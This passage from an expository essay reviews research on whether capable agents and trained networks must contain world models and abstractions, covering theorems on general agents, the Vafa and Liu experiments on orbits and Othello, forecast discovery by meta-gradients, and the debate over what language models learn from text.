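With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve longer sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate estimates for them, but the average error still fell as they learned to achieve longer goals.

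The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals depend only on the next step. If a robot rolls forward because this gives it the best chance of touching a wall on the next step, the tester learns that no other command gives a better chance, but not whether that chance is, say, 0.9 or 0.2.

The tester recovers a one-step model, which is Ring's standard example of low-level knowledge. The model gives a probability for each separate state, but it doesn't group the states into rooms or leave out details such as the wallpaper. Someone could calculate every forecast about walls from these probabilities, but the agent may not have done so. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also assume that the agent observes the complete state, so it doesn't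 face the main difficulty for Ring's robot, which is to work out from a few pixels what it can't see.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the complete state. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The best policy for these goals is to pick a bet and then wander at random. The agent needs to know only which bet is more likely to succeed, and it may win without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Ring's robot has only observations, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the case that matters for his description.

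Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to Ring's problem. They ask what an agent's memory must contain if the agent isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two houses. One has striped wallpaper at the entrance and the kitchen on the left at the end of the hallway, while the other has dotted wallpaper and the kitchen on the right. The end of the hallway looks the same in both. Suppose also that a wrong turn loses 0.5 of the reward, that discounting multiplies this loss by 0.9, and that the robot's expected total is never more than 0.045 below the best possible. Then the robot can turn the wrong way at most one time in ten, since 0.045 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1. An observer could therefore guess the house from the robot's turn with at least 90 per cent accuracy, so the robot's memory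 must contain at least that much information about the house.

However, the robot could meet this requirement by remembering only "striped" or "turn left". Yamin and colleagues can show that the memory contains a model of the local environment only if the agent can also predict the values of additional goals that test what each action would do next. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result, that agents whose average performance on certain prediction tasks is good enough must have a predictive internal state. But *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) finds that competence with a limited set of actions implies only a partial model, covering those actions. An agent's behaviour therefore reveals more about its model when the agent can do a wider range of tasks, but none of these theorems shows that the agent must divide its world into rooms.

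### Good predictions without the underlying law

Vafa and colleagues approached the question through learning. If a network has grasped a certain structure, they reasoned, it should rely on that structure when it learns something new from a few examples. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect.)

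Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. The force follows from Newton's law, so a network that had learned the law should need few examples. The network's predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was a cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

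The network had observations but no actions, because planets don't respond to its predictions. In another experiment, which is closer to Ring's robot, networks received sequences of moves along a line of up to five positions and learned to predict the next move. From position 1, the moves "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both lead to position 3. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label and trained the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that represents position should then give the same label after both sequences, and should usually distinguish position 3 from position 4. The table shows scores for these two abilities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is the recurrent type that Wijmans and colleagues used, and a transformer is the type behind most language models.

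| Network and task | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training, Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The move that the networks rated most likely was always legal on the line and legal about 90 per cent of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer to recognise when two games had reached the same board. The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, the boards it drew were often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, so this grouping is coarser than causal states and too coarse to predict the rest of the game.

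Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure with planets came partly from how the data was given to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it learned this imperfectly, since a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to prevent small errors from growing. When a network was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Limiting the input to the last two positions reversed this, with the force recovered almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

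A network of this type can learn to compute the force, but Liu and colleagues restricted it to two positions only because they already knew the physics. The network with the longer record predicted better, so an agent trained only to predict accurately would have had no reason to prefer Newton's law.

Their evidence comes from probes, which don't show how these networks would handle a new task. Still, their result changes what the original failure means for high-level knowledge. The shape of an orbit is based on a planet's positions, but it is not visible in any one of them and stays the same throughout the orbit. It would count as an abstraction by most of the definitions considered so far. A network that has learned this shape has a different abstraction from Newton's, one that helps with orbits but is of little use for a falling apple. Testing for one particular abstraction, such as Newton's,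 can easily miss others like this one.

### Whether agents find abstractions without help

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) describes an early example of an agent that found abstractions for itself. The agent, a simulated robot, began with no information about what its sensors measured or what its motor commands did. It grouped sensors with similar readings and worked out that its distance sensors formed a ring. It identified commands for turning and for moving forward by observing how the readings changed, then learned to follow paths and to map the places those paths connected. Pierce and Kuipers designed this sequence of steps, so the robot discovered the content of each level of abstraction but did not choose the levels. Schaul and Ring's generated forecasts needed less of this guidance but required a complete model of the world.

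More recent work lets an agent learn which forecasts to make. A forecast consists of a question, such as "How many steps until I reach a wall?", and a learned answer. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) applies *meta-gradients* to the questions:

1. The agent learns for a while, both to do its main task and to answer its current questions.
2. The program calculates how a small change to each question would have affected the agent's performance on the main task after that learning.
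3. It changes the questions slightly in the direction that would have helped, and the agent continues learning.

The same network produces the agent's behaviour and its answers. A question can be useful even if the agent never consults the answer, because learning to answer it improves features that the agent also uses to choose its actions.

*Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021) gives agents their own predictions as inputs, as Ring did. In Monsoon World, a small simulated environment, the best action depends on a season that the agent has to infer. One agent received two forecasts hand-designed to track the seasons. Another had to discover two forecasts, starting from equal weights on all actions and all observations. The second agent did about as well as the first, which is encouraging because nobody told it what to predict. But its forecasts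 were about weighted combinations of raw observations, so both would belong to Ring's layer 1. To represent a doorway, the agent would have to discover forecasts about other forecasts, ten layers further up, and every layer would have to be useful for the main task before the agent had a forecast for the doorway.

*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) describes a method that builds maps without such layers. An agent moves around a grid, sees an image at each place, and has to reconstruct which places are neighbours. In one test environment, two rooms share an identical patch of 3 by 3 squares. The method can assign several hidden states to the same appearance and use the order of the images to decide which one applies, so the map has a separate entry for each room. The designers, though, chose to represent the world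 as a set of connected places.

Networks without such a design give mixed results. The blind agents developed something like a map, but the ones with cameras apparently did not. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents foraging in a simulated world encode their position but do not yet use structured maps. Agents seem to find abstractions unaided when a task is hard without them, as it was for the blind agents. None of these systems has discovered many layers of forecasts like those Ring designed by hand.

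### Models trained on text

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. For example, the correct next word after "A watched pot never" is "boils", but someone watching a pot of water on a hot stove should expect it to boil.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had argued the other side in a 2023 interview with Patel, saying that to predict the next word really well, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it. If a story describes a cook who puts a pot on the stove and waits, a good predictor needs to know that water boils. Most text about kitchens is not proverbs, and a model can learn to tell the two apart from context.

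Sutskever is surely right that knowledge of the world helps to predict text, but it is unclear how much of it prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks were trained on millions of games and learned enough about the board to make mostly legal moves, but did not use the whole board when they learned something new. This shows that Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the model predicting text "really well". The networks were much smaller than current language models and learned only from lists of moves, so they don't show what a large model learns from ordinary text.

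*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a larger model, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way through a grid. The experimenters trained probes to predict from the model's internal state whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On larger grids, the probes picked the exact squares of the agent and the goal less often, but their predictions stayed fairly close on average. This suggests that the model maintains a rough map. However, the prompt had given it the entire grid, so unlike the blind agents, it did not have to infer a layout from separate readings.

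A language model would also do well on CYC's questions about canes and pillows, because it can draw on what people have written about their experience of carrying canes. Whether this counts as high-level knowledge in Ring's sense depends on what "its sensorimotor stream" refers to. If the stream is the text, the model has detected regularities in how people write about canes. Those regularities are based on people's sensations of weight, but the model has never had any sensations that it could use them to predict.

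The model may still know something about canes even though it learned from other people, since the robot with copied knowledge also learned nothing for itself. But that robot had the same sensors and wheels as the original, so it could check what it had received, whereas a model that only reads and writes can't lift a cane to check what it has read.

Many language models can now run the programs they write. A model that predicts what its program will print before running it has made a prediction about its own stream, which the output can prove wrong. Some models also receive further training in which rewards depend on whether their programs work. Sutton's objection is therefore weaker for programming than for canes. But if a model corrects itself during a conversation and its weights stay fixed, it will start the next conversation with the same mistaken expectation.

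An engineer could test this by connecting a language model to a robot arm and having the model predict the arm's force sensor reading before each lift. Its first predictions would show how much of what people have written about weight carries over to this arm. The engineer could then put lead inside one of the canes and see whether the model predicts a heavier load the next time the arm picks up that cane.
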